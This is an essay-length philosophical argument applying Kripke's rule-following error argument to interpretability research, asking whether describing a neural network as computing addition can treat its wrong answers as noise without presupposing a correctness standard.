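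So choosing addition as the ideal makes it easy to *state* which outputs would be errors, if addition is the right standard for the network. That condition needs its own support, and it is easy to overlook because "function" has two meanings. In mathematics, a function pairs each input with an output, and short-carry addition is as much a function as addition is. In ordinary speech, a thing's function is its job. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) uses the word in this second way when it describes functional understanding as knowing what something is supposed to do without knowing how it does it. "Supposed to" already implies a correctness standard. Someone who finds that a network closely matches the mathematical function of addition, and then says that adding is the network's function, switches from the first meaning to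 the second, and the close match doesn't show that the second claim is true, although it may be.

### Five meanings of "noise"

The word "noise" is ambiguous in a similar way. When researchers call a residual noise, they may mean that it is:

- random: it varies unpredictably even when the input stays the same
- small: its size is below some threshold
- unexplained: nobody has found the pattern behind it
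- irrelevant: removing it would not change the effect under study
- wrong: it makes the system give an answer that it should not give

These properties often occur together, but any of them can occur without the others. In the table, "irrelevant" means irrelevant to which answer the network gives.

| Residual | Random | Small | Unexplained | Irrelevant | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The term −2.5 cos(w(a − b)) in the addition network | no | yes | no | yes | no |
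| An extra 1,000 on every logit | no | no | no | yes | no |
| The jumble of frequencies in the multiplication network, before Nguyen relabeled the numbers | no | no | yes | no | no |
| A language model's choice of 3 one time and 7 the next, when asked for a prime below 10 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| The adder's answer of 0901 to 555 + 446 | no | no | no | no | only if it ought to add |

The extra 1,000 has no effect because the answer and the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. But a tiny residual can change the answer when two logits are almost equal, as they would be if the network used only frequency 14. Behavior can also be both random and wrong, as in the large language models' carrying faults.

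Calling a residual random, small, unexplained or irrelevant also requires prior choices. A trained network of the kind described here gives the same residual every time it receives the same input, but a new training run would produce a different one, so whether the residual counts as random depends on what one holds fixed. "Small" needs a scale, "unexplained" depends on what people know at the time, and "irrelevant" needs a chosen effect. Unlike "wrong", none of these labels requires by definition a view about what the network *should* answer. Someone who studies why the network answers 37 to 100 + 50 can find out which parts are irrelevant to that answer without asking whether it is correct. If the chosen effect is accuracy, however, judging relevance does require the right answer.

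If a small, unexplained residual changes a network's answer, that doesn't show that the answer is wrong, but the ambiguity of "noise" can make it seem to. Someone might call the residual noise because it is small and has no visible pattern, then argue that noise isn't part of what the network computes, so any answer the residual changes must be a mistake. That conclusion doesn't follow from the residual's size or lack of a visible pattern. The residual is also relevant to any answer it changes.

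### Sullivan's test for good idealizations

Perhaps departures from an idealization can be treated as errors if the idealization is a good one. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives criteria for separating successful idealizations of AI systems from deceptive ones. She starts by comparing the ideal gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometers, while nitrogen from farms travels much farther. The Dutch health institute later removed this assumption because it put too much of the blame on farms. Both the law and the model contain falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't explain what was wrong with the model.

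Sullivan's framework asks about four things, and an idealization fails if it falls short on any of them or if they don't fit together:

- Purpose: what is the explanation for, and is that appropriate where people use it?
- Practice: what kind of idealization is it, and what justifies that kind?
- Ideals and rules: what values guide the practice, and which tests put them to work?
- User-facing explanation: do the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and its limits?

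She applies this mainly to LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each feature of an input contributed to a decision, such as how much an applicant's debt contributed to the refusal of a loan. She treats them as attempts at minimalist idealization and proposes three possible tests. Let b be the AI system and e the simplified model that explains it. The *map* test requires e(x) = b(x) for every input x. The *elimination* test requires that b's decision stay the same when the features that are irrelevant according to e are removed. The *prob* test relaxes either test so that it only has to hold with a probability above some threshold t.

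LIME and SHAP do poorly. In one study Sullivan cites, the best method of this type agreed with the system it explained only about 85% of the time. She suspects that even a threshold of 0.8 may be too low for a claim about causes. Agreement also isn't enough, because other researchers produced LIME and SHAP explanations that hid the most important feature.

The tests also apply to circuits, except that researchers remove parts of the network instead of features of the input. The description of the network that adds modulo 113 does well. It passes the map test because its formula gives the same answer as the network on every test question. It also passes a version of the elimination test, because the network's answers stay the same when only the ten key directions pass from the neurons to the logits. However, neither test checks every intermediate step.

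Purpose matters at least as much for circuits. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, contrast LIME, which explains single decisions, with circuit research, which tries to show how a whole system works and so to predict what it will do in new situations. They describe the image classifier CLIP, which labels an apple as a phone if someone sticks a note reading "phone" on it. Ordinary testing had not revealed this, but researchers who looked inside found neurons that respond both to pictures of things and to their written names, which makes the behavior easy to predict. If circuit descriptions are meant to support such predictions, leaving out the inputs on which a network departs from the ideal can defeat their purpose. For example, the description "this network adds" may be enough to explain how the network gets most of its sums, but not to decide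 whether to trust it on sums with long carries.

The criterion about users matters less, because most readers of circuit descriptions are researchers who know that the fit is imperfect. It becomes more important when people who haven't seen the measurements read a claim like "the network has learned to add".

Sullivan also distinguishes two easily confused questions. The *model-model* question is how well an explanation represents the AI system, and the *model-world* question is how the AI system represents the world. Her map test, as applied to a circuit description, addresses the model-model question, because the description is measured against the network. If the description predicts 1001 and the network outputs 0901, the description, not the network, has failed the test on that input.

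## Kripke's error argument against ideal dispositions

Saying that the network, and not just its description, has failed at 555 + 446 requires a standard of correctness that applies to the network itself. Philosophers have looked for decades for a similar standard that applies to people who mean something by a word. A popular candidate is the answer a person would give under ideal conditions, when nothing distracts or confuses her. In his error argument, Kripke concludes that nobody can say which conditions are ideal without first deciding what the person means.

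### The argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the name Smith to the person in Kripke's error complaint who regularly goes wrong with carrying. Suppose that Smith never carries at all. She adds each column separately and writes down the last digit of each total, except in the leftmost column, where she writes the whole total. For two-digit numbers x and y, this gives

Smith's answer = x + y, if the units digits add up to nine or less
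Smith's answer = x + y − 10, otherwise

Smith correctly answers 46 to 12 + 34, but she answers 28 to 19 + 19 and 115 to 68 + 57. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 add up to ten or more, so she gets 45% of two-digit sums wrong. Her answers fit a well-defined function, which one could call no-carry addition. Most people would still say that she means addition by "+" and is bad at it.

The argument comes from the second chapter of *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, where Kripke also applies it to machines, which can break down. It runs as follows:

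1. People are disposed to make systematic mistakes, as Smith is.
2. If a person means whatever function her answers fit, then each of her answers is correct for that function. Smith means no-carry addition, and 28 is right.
3. To allow for mistakes, a dispositional account must therefore ignore some of her dispositions and count only those she would have under ideal conditions.
4. Ideal conditions are those under which she would give the right answers for the function she means, and nobody can specify them without saying which function that is.
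5. So the account assumes the fact about meaning that it was supposed to explain.

The word "systematic" matters in the first premise. If Smith forgot to carry one time in fifty, we could identify the slip by comparing it with her other answers to the same question. Because she forgets every time, she gives no better answers to 19 + 19 that we could use instead.

Boghossian shows that the second premise also holds outside arithmetic. On a dark night, someone may be disposed to call a horsey-looking cow a "horse". If her dispositions fix what she means, then "horse" means *horse or cow*, and she was right about the cow. He also points out that this simple kind of theory makes error impossible by definition. If someone never misidentified an animal, the theory would assign her word the right meaning, but it would still imply that she *couldn't* misidentify one.

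Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Two people could agree on everything Smith says and does and still disagree about which conditions are ideal for her. One thinks she means addition, so ideal conditions are those in which she remembers to carry. The other thinks she means no-carry addition, so her conditions are already ideal and a lesson in carrying would confuse her. Both accounts are consistent, and we can't choose between them by asking which conditions are ideal unless we can identify those conditions in a way that doesn't depend on which account is true.

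Boghossian describes this as the search for a property, M, that a disposition has exactly when it is a disposition to use a word correctly. The theory must describe M without mentioning meaning or anything else that presupposes it, such as what a person believes or intends. Most replies to Kripke amount to proposals for M.

### Checking and correcting

In *The Individual Strikes Back*, Blackburn (1984) objects that the argument ignores "surrounding dispositions". People are disposed to give answers, but also to withdraw them and give others. He proposes that by "+" a person means the function that fits her *extended* dispositions. An answer fits these if it is the one she is disposed to give and keep after investigation, or the one she would accept if she repeated procedures she is disposed to use, even if she would never actually repeat them that many times. The first condition covers mistakes,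 and the second covers numbers too large for her to handle.

Suppose that Smith puts 19 marbles in a bowl, adds another 19 and counts 38. If she then crosses out her earlier answer of 28 and keeps 38, Blackburn's first clause gives the result most people want. But a person who meant no-carry addition would see no conflict between the two numbers, because she never used "+" for counting things in a bowl.

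Blackburn thinks this holds generally. He regards as a philosopher's fiction the person who secretly follows a deviant rule but behaves like everyone else until the deviant case comes up. He imagines a bricklayer who is told to add bricks to a stack two at a time and takes this to mean two at a time up to 1,000 and four at a time after that. If the bricklayer can't carry four bricks, he may object to the foreman long before the stack reaches 1,000.

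This is a convincing account of how people find out what someone means, but whether it answers the fourth premise depends on what counts as investigation. If Smith checks her answer by doing the column sum again, she gets 28 again. Kripke anticipated an appeal to correction by other people and had two objections. The first is that some people persist in their errors however often others correct them. The second is that "correction" might mean replacing wrong answers with right ones, which is circular, or it might mean any outside influence, in which case someone could persuade a suggestible person to change her answer from 38 to 28.

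Blackburn could avoid this by naming a particular check, such as counting, since one can describe counting without mentioning the sum. But people lose count. If someone adds 4,816 and 2,957 in columns on paper and gets 7,773, then counts the marbles in two piles of those sizes and gets 7,771, she will trust the written sum. So people sometimes use counting to correct the column method and sometimes do the reverse. A complete list of which method they trust in each case would look a lot like a list of which method gives the right answer.

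The second clause doesn't help Smith either. If she repeats her usual procedure on very long numbers, she gets the values of no-carry addition. Even for 19 + 19, the procedure gives 28 while the marbles give 38, so the two clauses pick out different answers unless "accept" in the second clause means "accept after checking", in which case the account depends on the check again. Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu add in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that to *use* a procedure is already to follow a rule, so Blackburn assumes what he has to explain. He can say only that her answers conform to a procedure, but they conform to many different procedures.

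Jackman, in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, takes the idea of surrounding dispositions further and rejects the third premise. He argues that Kripke's objections work only against theories that tie a word's meaning to a few dispositions. On a holistic theory, a person's words mean whatever makes the best overall sense of everything she has said or is disposed to say. No single disposition has to be infallible, and nobody has to specify ideal conditions. A disposition is mistaken if it conflicts with the rest. For example, someone might call a distant, badly lit raccoon a "cat", but this conflicts with her disposition to call it a "raccoon" from close up and her belief that cats don't turn into raccoons when people approach them.

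Many of Smith's dispositions are out of line in this way. She answers 38 to 18 + 20, where nothing needs carrying, and 28 to 19 + 19. Yet she would agree that moving one marble from a pile of 20 to a pile of 18 doesn't change the total. Her method also gives 10 for 19 + 1, and she surely doesn't believe that putting a marble in a bowl can leave nine fewer in it. If she means addition by "+", most of what she says is true, and the answers 28 and 10 are false.

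A conflict shows that something must be revised, but not what. Kripke's skeptic reinterprets the other words too. Perhaps by "count" a person has always meant *quount*, which is the same as counting unless someone made the heap by joining two heaps, one of them with 57 or more items, in which case the answer is 5. A skeptic about Smith could likewise say that 28 is right and her count of 38 was the mistake.

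When a speaker's dispositions conflict, Jackman answers that the more deeply entrenched one determines what she means. He suggests that entrenchment could depend on which beliefs she would give up if she knew about all the conflicts. This test has an advantage over "conditions under which she adds correctly" because it doesn't mention addition. But it appeals to an idealized process of changing one's mind, and people can be systematically bad at that too. Someone might always give up whichever belief she formed last, for instance. Jackman says that his argument doesn't depend on this particular test, and that the skeptic has to show that *no* version could work. He also accepts that if the deeper dispositions favor the deviant function, the speaker meant that function all along. That is surprising, but it leaves a fact about what she meant. It also seems right for a Smith who defends 28 against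 every bowl of marbles, since it would be odd to insist that she means addition and is just very stubborn.

One can also attack the first premise. *Meaning, mistake and miscalculation* adapts Blackburn's proposal and argues that, for many ordinary words, it makes no sense to suppose that a person is disposed to make systematic mistakes. If a man calls a certain shade "red" on every occasion, in every light and after every comparison, it is hard to say what his mistake would be. The argument is less persuasive for "+", because there are several ways to find a sum and they can give different answers.

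### Idealizing as scientists do

Some of Kripke's critics think that he holds theories of meaning to a standard no science could meet. To cover numbers too large for anyone to add, a dispositionalist has to say what a person would answer with a bigger brain. Kripke asks how anyone could know what would happen if his brain were "stuffed with extra brain matter", and leaves the question to science fiction writers. Boghossian reports that Jerry Fodor replied with the example of ideal gases. Physicists know that the volume of an ideal gas would vary inversely with its pressure, even though nobody knows everything that would be true if molecules satisfied the conditions of the ideal gas laws. Similarly, one could know that a person with unlimited memory and time would give the sum, without knowing much else about her.

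Boghossian agrees that Kripke's demand is unreasonable, but adds that only some idealizations reveal what a thing is disposed to do, while others describe a different thing. A tortoise, for example, doesn't have the ability to overtake a hare just because it would overtake one if it were much bigger and faster. Nobody has a general account of which idealizations do which. Boghossian thinks that for large numbers, it is up to Kripke to show that the idealization is bad.

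Fodor's reply, which was about large numbers, is less effective against mistakes. One can state the conditions for an ideal gas without mentioning the law they lead to. Similarly, ideal conditions for adding could include enough time, a good memory and no distractions, without mentioning the sum. Removing tiredness and distraction would prevent ordinary slips. But Smith isn't tired or distracted, and with unlimited time and memory she would still give the no-carry answer to every question. She would answer 38 only if a step were added to her procedure. That step would repair a fault if she means addition, but if she means no-carry addition, it would change a procedure that was already correct.

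Many scientific laws hold only "other things being equal". Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey's *When Other Things Aren't Equal* (1995) addresses the worry that this phrase makes such laws empty, since "other things being equal, Fs are G" might mean no more than "Fs are G, except when they aren't". Pietroski and Rey reply that nobody has to list the exceptions in advance. Roughly, they require that whenever an F fails to be G, some independent factor explains the failure, where a factor is independent if it also explains something else. If Smith has a fever and gets 12 + 34 wrong, the fever may explain her wrong answer, and it also explains her temperature and headache. "She was in whatever state makes her get 12 + 34 wrong" explains nothing else, so it doesn't count.

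This is a good answer to the charge that the law is empty, and it helps with Smith's case. Suppose she missed the week of school when her class learned to carry. That explains why she answers 28 and also why she can't do long multiplication, so "other things being equal, Smith gives the sum" meets the requirement despite her errors. But "other things being equal, Smith gives the no-carry sum" also meets it, since it has no exceptions to explain. Even "other things being equal, Smith gives 5 whenever one of the numbers is 57 or more" may meet it. It fails on 68 + 57, where she says 115, but her habit of adding column by column explains both that answer and her answers to small sums.

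In 1999, John Earman and John Roberts made a similar complaint about the requirement in general. "Other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity" seems to meet it, because whenever a sphere doesn't conduct, its molecular structure explains why and also explains many other things. Pietroski and Rey wanted to keep hedged laws from being empty. A requirement can do that and still allow many such laws to be true of Smith at once, but a theory of meaning needs something that picks out one of them.

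### A clear head

Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) proposes ideal conditions that are fairly easy to check. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his view, a person means addition by "+" if she is stably disposed to reply with the sum in the overwhelming majority of *normal situations*. A situation is normal if nothing inside or outside her interferes with her general cognitive functioning. For example, she isn't drunk, exhausted or badly hungover, and there are no mind-altering chemicals in the air. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of other answers to correct sums tends toward zero as she answers more questions. She may still slip occasionally, as long as it is rational to be nearly certain that she will give the sum. Warren notes that this definition of "normal" doesn't use the notion of meaning.

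Miller and Sultanescu object that the disposition Warren describes fits two stories about a speaker, Jones. Jones could mean addition and answer correctly, or mean some other function and keep answering incorrectly by giving the sum. A satisfactory account of normal situations would have to exclude the second story for each of infinitely many functions, and they don't see how it could do that except by stipulating that Jones means addition.

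A defender of Warren can reply that his theory says what meaning addition *consists in*. If it consists in having this disposition, then the second story is false, even if it implies no logical contradiction. Miller and Sultanescu discuss this reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*. They want to know what entitles anyone to claim that a description of normal situations can single out addition without presupposing that Jones means it, and they say that their argument isn't about logical consistency. Their question is fair, but it doesn't refute Warren, who has offered a description. One could ask a similar question about any theory of what something consists in.

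Smith is a more concrete problem, because Warren's description applies to her and gives an answer. She is sober and rested. On two-digit sums she gives about 0.8 wrong answers for every right one, and the ratio doesn't shrink with practice. It rises with longer numbers, which have more columns to carry from. With ten-digit numbers she gives the sum less than once in 200 tries. But her ratio of other answers to *no-carry* sums is zero, so by Warren's test she means no-carry addition and makes no mistakes.

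Warren's full theory builds the disposition to add out of simpler ones and applies the test to those. This helps with very large numbers, but presumably not with Smith, since carrying is one of the simpler steps and she isn't disposed to do it. Båve (2020) offers another recent version of dispositionalism, in which certain claims about what the speaker would do have to be true only "sufficiently often" over a period. This also allows for lapses, but not for a speaker who never carries.

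A dispositionalist could accept the verdict that Smith means no-carry addition. This might even be right if she has no other way of checking a sum. It is harder to accept if she crosses out her 28 after counting the marbles, and to account for that correction, Warren would have to add something like Blackburn's extended dispositions.

Boghossian adds that ideal conditions must also deal with a person's other beliefs, which affect her judgments. Suppose a man believes a local farmer has been disguising cows as horses. Even in perfect light and with a clear head, he may look at a real horse and refuse to call it a "horse". There is no limit to the beliefs that could mislead someone in this way. Smith may leave out the carry because she thinks the small 1 her teacher used to write above the next column was only a reminder to check her work. To exclude such cases, the ideal conditions would have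 to require that she have no false beliefs about how to add. But a belief is false because of what it represents, and representation is part of what the theory is supposed to explain.

This objection seems to be the best support for the fourth premise. The obvious neutral conditions leave some sources of error in place, and the condition that would exclude them all uses terms that aren't neutral. Nobody has proved, however, that ideal conditions can't be described in neutral terms.

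### Agreement with other people

Another proposal is that Smith's 28 is wrong because everyone else says 38. Crispin Wright defended a view like this in 1980, although Boghossian notes that he later seemed to give it up. On this view, M is the property of agreeing with the community's actual dispositions, which one can describe without mentioning addition.

Boghossian objects that whole communities make systematic mistakes. If a cow on a dark night can fool one person, it can fool 17,000 people with similar eyes and brains, and then the theory again implies that "horse" means *horse or cow*. On the theory, Smith's answer is an error only because it is unusual. In a town where nobody carries, 28 would be correct, even if the marbles would astonish everybody there. Blackburn similarly argues that if everyone suddenly started saying that 57 + 68 is 5, that wouldn't make it wrong to go on saying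 125. He contrasts this with an orchestra in which the only standard is harmony with the other players, so that someone who plays a dissonant note is wrong just because the others are playing something else.

Kripke's own solution also brings in the community, but only to explain when people may *say* that someone means addition. They may say it if her answers agree with theirs often enough and her wrong answers look like computational mistakes rather than bizarre responses. Smith's answer of 28 is acceptable because most of her procedure is like other people's, but an answer of 5 for 68 + 57 would not be. Boghossian replies that nobody would insist on this agreement if they had reason to think that drink or old age had made them bad at arithmetic. They would want others to agree with their answers only when they were adding correctly. So agreement matters to them as evidence that someone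 is adding correctly, and the standard they care about is still the correct sum.

### Would and should

The objections so far have been that a dispositional theory is circular, because it can't pick out the right function without assuming what the person means. Kripke also objects that what someone *would* answer doesn't settle what she *should* answer. This normativity objection is separate from circularity and applies even to a theory that picks out the right function.

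A theory can avoid either charge and still face the other. Suppose psychologists discovered that Smith always carries when she adds in a room at exactly 17 degrees. "What Smith would say at 17 degrees" would then describe the sum without mentioning meaning, but it is unclear why her answers at 17 degrees should be the standard for her answers at 25. "What Smith would say if she answered as she should" has a standard built in, but is plainly circular.

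The example also shows how the charges are connected. Someone who thinks that Smith means no-carry addition would say that she starts making mistakes at 17 degrees. So the theory has to justify calling the conditions *ideal* as well as describe them in neutral terms, and it can't justify the label by pointing out that Smith adds correctly under those conditions.

Boghossian therefore sets two conditions for a dispositional theory. It must specify M without using the notion of meaning, and it must show that having M amounts to something like being correct, which people would be motivated to aim for. Blackburn is optimistic about the first condition and pessimistic about the second. He thinks dispositions can and must supply the standards for selecting which function a person means, but can't explain what it is to be faithful to a rule she adopted earlier.

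Boghossian isn't sure that every theory that met the first condition would leave something out. Suppose that M belonged to the dispositions a person has when her cognitive mechanisms are working properly, and that one could define "properly" without circularity. The theory would then describe how she would *ideally* respond, in a sense that already has some normative force. He concludes that one can't decide the matter in general and has to examine each proposal. Warren's normal situations may come close to this, since "interfering with cognitive functioning" suggests how a mind ought to work. But a mind can generally work well and still have learned the wrong way to add.

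The force of the normativity charge also depends on how strong the "should" is. Many commentators have taken Kripke to mean that Smith has an obligation to answer 38 whatever her goals are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes, Kripke said in a 2021 seminar that he meant only a conditional "should", on which Smith should answer 38 if she wants to be faithful to what she means by "+". This makes the charge easier to answer, because the conditional "should" is no more mysterious than the advice that she should leave now if she wants to catch the train. But if she means no-carry addition, being faithful to what she means requires her to answer 28. So the weaker "should" depends on first settling which function she means, and according to the error argument, dispositions can't settle that without circularity.

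Jackman thinks Kripke also asks for too much justification. Kripke wants something like a set of instructions in the speaker's mind for answering each new case. Jackman replies that an answer is justified if it fits with the rest of what the speaker says and would say. On this view, Smith should answer 38 because 28 clashes with so much else she accepts, including her own count of the marbles.

Even if all five steps of the argument hold, they show only that a certain kind of theory can't explain in other terms what Smith means, and there could still be a fact about it. Boghossian concludes that facts about meaning are real but irreducible, so it may simply be true that Smith means addition. Kripke had called this kind of move "desperate" because it leaves the nature of the state mysterious. Boghossian's view allows 28 to be a mistake, but it gives no method for telling from what someone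 does which function they mean.

Guardo argues that mainstream dispositionalism, including Warren's version, would fail even if it could handle mistakes, large numbers and normativity. In later work, described in the encyclopedia's notes, he defends a dispositional theory that gives up trying to derive standards of correctness from dispositions and revises the notion of meaning so that it doesn't require such standards. On a theory like that, 28 still isn't the sum of 19 and 19, but nothing about what Smith means makes it the wrong answer for her to give.

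## The error argument applied to circuit descriptions

Like Smith, some language models add badly, and researchers still describe them as adding. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave three mid-sized models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% of them right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. (The models date from 2021 to 2024, and today's best ones are far stronger.)

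According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the models represent each number by its position along a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The position on the circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit, for example. The models use the positions of a and b to compute the positions of a + b, and then convert these into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark worked out the details mainly for GPT-J. The procedure they describe gives the exact sum, but GPT-J gives a different answer to 1,950 of the 10,000 questions.

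A version of Kripke's error argument asks what entitles anyone to leave those answers out:

1. A network's weights determine all its outputs, including the wrong ones, so what they realize is g.
2. If f and g differ, a description on which the network computes f must class some of its outputs as noise.
3. Classing an output as noise requires a standard that favors f over g.
4. That standard is either f itself, a fact about the weights that one can state without mentioning f, or a fact outside the network.
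5. Using f itself is circular. So the description has earned its claim only if one of the other two works.

It is circular to say that GPT-J computes a + b because it gives the sum whenever noise doesn't interfere, if the outputs counted as noise are simply the 1,950 that aren't the sum. The same reasoning would show that GPT-J computes the function that is always 100, because it answers 100 whenever noise doesn't interfere. This requires counting far more outputs as noise, but anyone who objects to the amount is appealing to closeness of fit, and g fits better than either function.

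She could also look at the pattern of the failures. Barman and colleagues expect a system that has learned a rule to get gradually worse on longer numbers because of limits on memory and numerical precision ("performance issues"). The models they studied instead collapse on numbers longer than those in training, which Barman and colleagues take as a sign that the models never learned the rule. The shape of the decline is evidence about how a network works, but they measure it by counting correct sums, which already takes f as the standard. Smith's accuracy also falls steadily as numbers get longer, because of her procedure, not her memory.

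### When every answer is right

The argument barely applies to the network that adds modulo 113. Nearly every internal value differs from the value given in the network's description, but f and g are the same, so there are no outputs to class as noise.

A skeptic could instead apply the argument to a single step. According to the description, the neurons supply cos(w(a + b)), but they actually supply something slightly different. Yet replacing their values with the ideal ones leaves the network's answers unchanged. That comparison is with g, so it doesn't depend on addition. Nanda and colleagues calculated the loss from the correct sums, but the figures would be the same if they had used the original network's answers, because the two match on every question.

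This check doesn't help with GPT-J's wrong answers, because a residual that changes an answer isn't irrelevant to it.

The modular network was in a similar position earlier in its training. By about 1,400 passes through the training data, it had memorized the training questions. Between then and about 9,400 passes, the trigonometric circuit formed, while the loss on the test questions stayed flat. The memorized answers faded and the test accuracy jumped only after that. So for a while, the network contained much of its eventual circuit but still failed on most of the questions it hadn't seen.

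*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends this work to other operations, describes the general algorithm before the jump as "heavily hampered by 'noise'" from the memorized one. One could instead describe the network as computing a table of memorized answers, with a growing trigonometric signal as the noise. The first description seems more natural when we know how training ended, but that outcome isn't a fact about the network's weights before the jump.

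### Listing the exceptions

A possible objection to the second premise is that a description can name f without discarding anything. For example, "the network adds two-digit numbers correctly, except that it answers 28 to 19 + 19" accounts for every output.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, developed a formal method along these lines. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain part of the network holds the sum of the first two numbers. To test it, they would copy that part's values from a run on 5 + 1 + 7 into a run on 2 + 3 + 4. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 6 + 4 = 10. They measure faithfulness as the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output.

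No single hypothesis about partial sums worked perfectly in the middle of the network, so the researchers assigned different inputs to different hypotheses. Inputs that fit none of them go to a *trivial model*, which doesn't describe intermediate steps. The *strength* of the description is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. On a second task, with 64 logic questions, single hypotheses covered at most about half of the inputs with perfect faithfulness, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. Assigning every input to the trivial model always gives perfect faithfulness, but the description then explains nothing.

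GPT-2 small answered all these questions correctly, so the leftover inputs involved only value departures. A similar description of GPT-J would also have to list its 1,950 wrong answers.

A skeptic can accept every description of this kind, because together with its exceptions it describes g, just as addition with exceptions describes quus. If "except" only joins two parts of a definition, the network computes g and has made no mistakes. But if it marks the exceptions as failures, the description still treats them as noise. Any function could also come before "except". For example, "GPT-J always answers 100, except on these inputs" is just as accurate if the list is long enough.

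Another way to avoid discarding outputs is to narrow the claim. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) tests whether language models follow a logical procedure when they judge how two sentences are related. Among the examples that the model labels correctly, it looks for the largest set on which the model matches the procedure. On such a set f and g agree, so the second premise doesn't apply. But the narrower claim leaves open what the model computes on the other examples, including all those it gets wrong.

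So the objection gives us a way to describe a network without calling anything noise, but we then have to give up the claim that the network computes f on all its inputs.

### Choosing f because it is short

Addition is a better starting point than "always 100" for describing GPT-J because it needs fewer exceptions. One could therefore object to the third premise that researchers may choose f for its brevity, without any view about what the network should answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly hold that a good explanation uses regularities to compress the data, but they add that not every compression explains, since a zip file gives no insight into its contents.

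If all GPT-J's answers are numbers from 0 to 198, each takes about 7.6 bits, and the full table of 10,000 answers takes about 76,000 bits. The formula a + b, together with a list of the exceptions and GPT-J's answers to them, takes only about 22,000 bits. For Llama3.1-8B, which has only 200 exceptions, the same kind of description takes about 3,000 bits. The exceptions are then "noise" in the sense that describing them takes extra bits.

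This is a good reason to write "a + b", but it doesn't make GPT-J's answers mistaken in the 1,950 cases where the formula fails to match them.

When mistakes follow a pattern, preferring the shortest description even counts against calling them mistakes. At 99% accuracy, the five-digit adder would get about 100 million of its 10 billion questions wrong. Listing those exceptions to addition would take more than two billion bits, whereas a rule for addition that stops carrying too early takes only a few lines. If such a rule accounts for the wrong answers, the shortest complete description is that the network follows this rule and always applies it correctly. The same reasoning applies to Smith's answers.

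The third premise therefore holds if "noise" has its disputed sense, outputs that don't belong to the function computed. But researchers who use f only as a compact summary don't need a standard of correctness.

### Coarse and fine descriptions

Someone could object that the first premise, that the weights realize g, is true at only one level of description. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for any information-processing system: the goal of the computation, the algorithm, and the physical implementation. Williams and colleagues point out that biological mechanisms also exist at several levels, none of which is the only real one. A network might then compute g at a fine level and f at a coarse one.

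A rival account of GPT-J seems to fit this idea. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama models and concluded that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers and raise the scores of matching answers. In Llama3-8B, for example, one neuron raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction falls in that range. No neuron finds the answer alone, but together they usually give the right answer the highest score. In this fine description, a wrong sum is just the answer that scored highest on that occasion, while in a coarser one, the model adds and sometimes gets the sum wrong.

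But a coarse description treats different states as the same, which only helps with value departures. In the invented adder, 0.97 and 0.88 can both count as a carry of 1, much as a range of voltages counts as 1 in a digital circuit. The answers 28 and 38 differ in any description that can state the sum. They count as the same if the description includes only the last digit. The network is then right about 19 + 19, but the function it computes is the last digit of the sum rather than addition, so making the description coarser has changed f as well as g.

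Marr's other levels don't remove the problem either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation is faithful to a network's algorithm to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's at each layer. An explanation that matched GPT-J perfectly would therefore reproduce its wrong sums. These could count as mistakes at the level of goals, because a system with the goal of adding fails when it doesn't give the sum. But some fact, either in GPT-J's weights or outside the model, would have to give it that goal, as the fourth premise requires.

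### Discovery, evidence and meaning

People who suspect that circuit research assumes the right answers could mean any of three things:

- Discovery: researchers use known right answers to find circuits.
- Evidence: researchers use known right answers to check the circuits they have found.
- Meaning: the claim that a network computes f has no content without right answers.

The claim about discovery is often true. Nikankin and colleagues searched for circuits using only questions that the models answered correctly, and Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the effects of their helices under the same restriction. Both cite noise reduction as a reason. Nguyen used the mathematical structure of multiplication to interpret a network that multiplies modulo 113.

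None of this implies the claim about meaning. A codebreaker may find the key to a cipher by guessing that a message contains the word "weather". Once she has the key, she can state it without mentioning the weather and use it to decode messages about other things. Similarly, Nguyen used knowledge of multiplication to find a new way to label the numbers. But under the new labels, anyone can measure how much of a neuron's activity is at a single frequency without knowing which answers are right, and the result doesn't depend on whether anyone wanted the network to multiply.

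The claim about evidence is more damaging to some studies, though it doesn't settle what "it computes f" means. Nikankin and colleagues report that their circuit accounts for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance on arithmetic. They tested it only on questions the model had answered correctly, where f and g agree, so the result isn't evidence for addition over a function that also matches the model's mistakes. Repeating the test on questions the model got wrong would show whether the circuit produces the same wrong answers.

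*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) defends a version of the claim about meaning. It argues that a machine can produce outputs that match the patterns of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a shared practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. Following Kripke, the paper adds that no fact about an isolated system determines what counts as continuing correctly.

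Even if this is true of following a rule, it is too strong for computing a function. "This network computes addition modulo 113" can mean that, for every pair of inputs, the network outputs their sum modulo 113. A reader has to know what addition is to understand that sentence, but does not have to believe that anyone ought to add. Someone who thought the network *should* multiply could check its outputs for all 12,769 pairs and agree that it adds.

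One does have to decide what the network's symbols stand for. Nguyen's network multiplies under one reading and adds exponents under the other. The choice of reading affects what the function is called, but not whether an output matches it.

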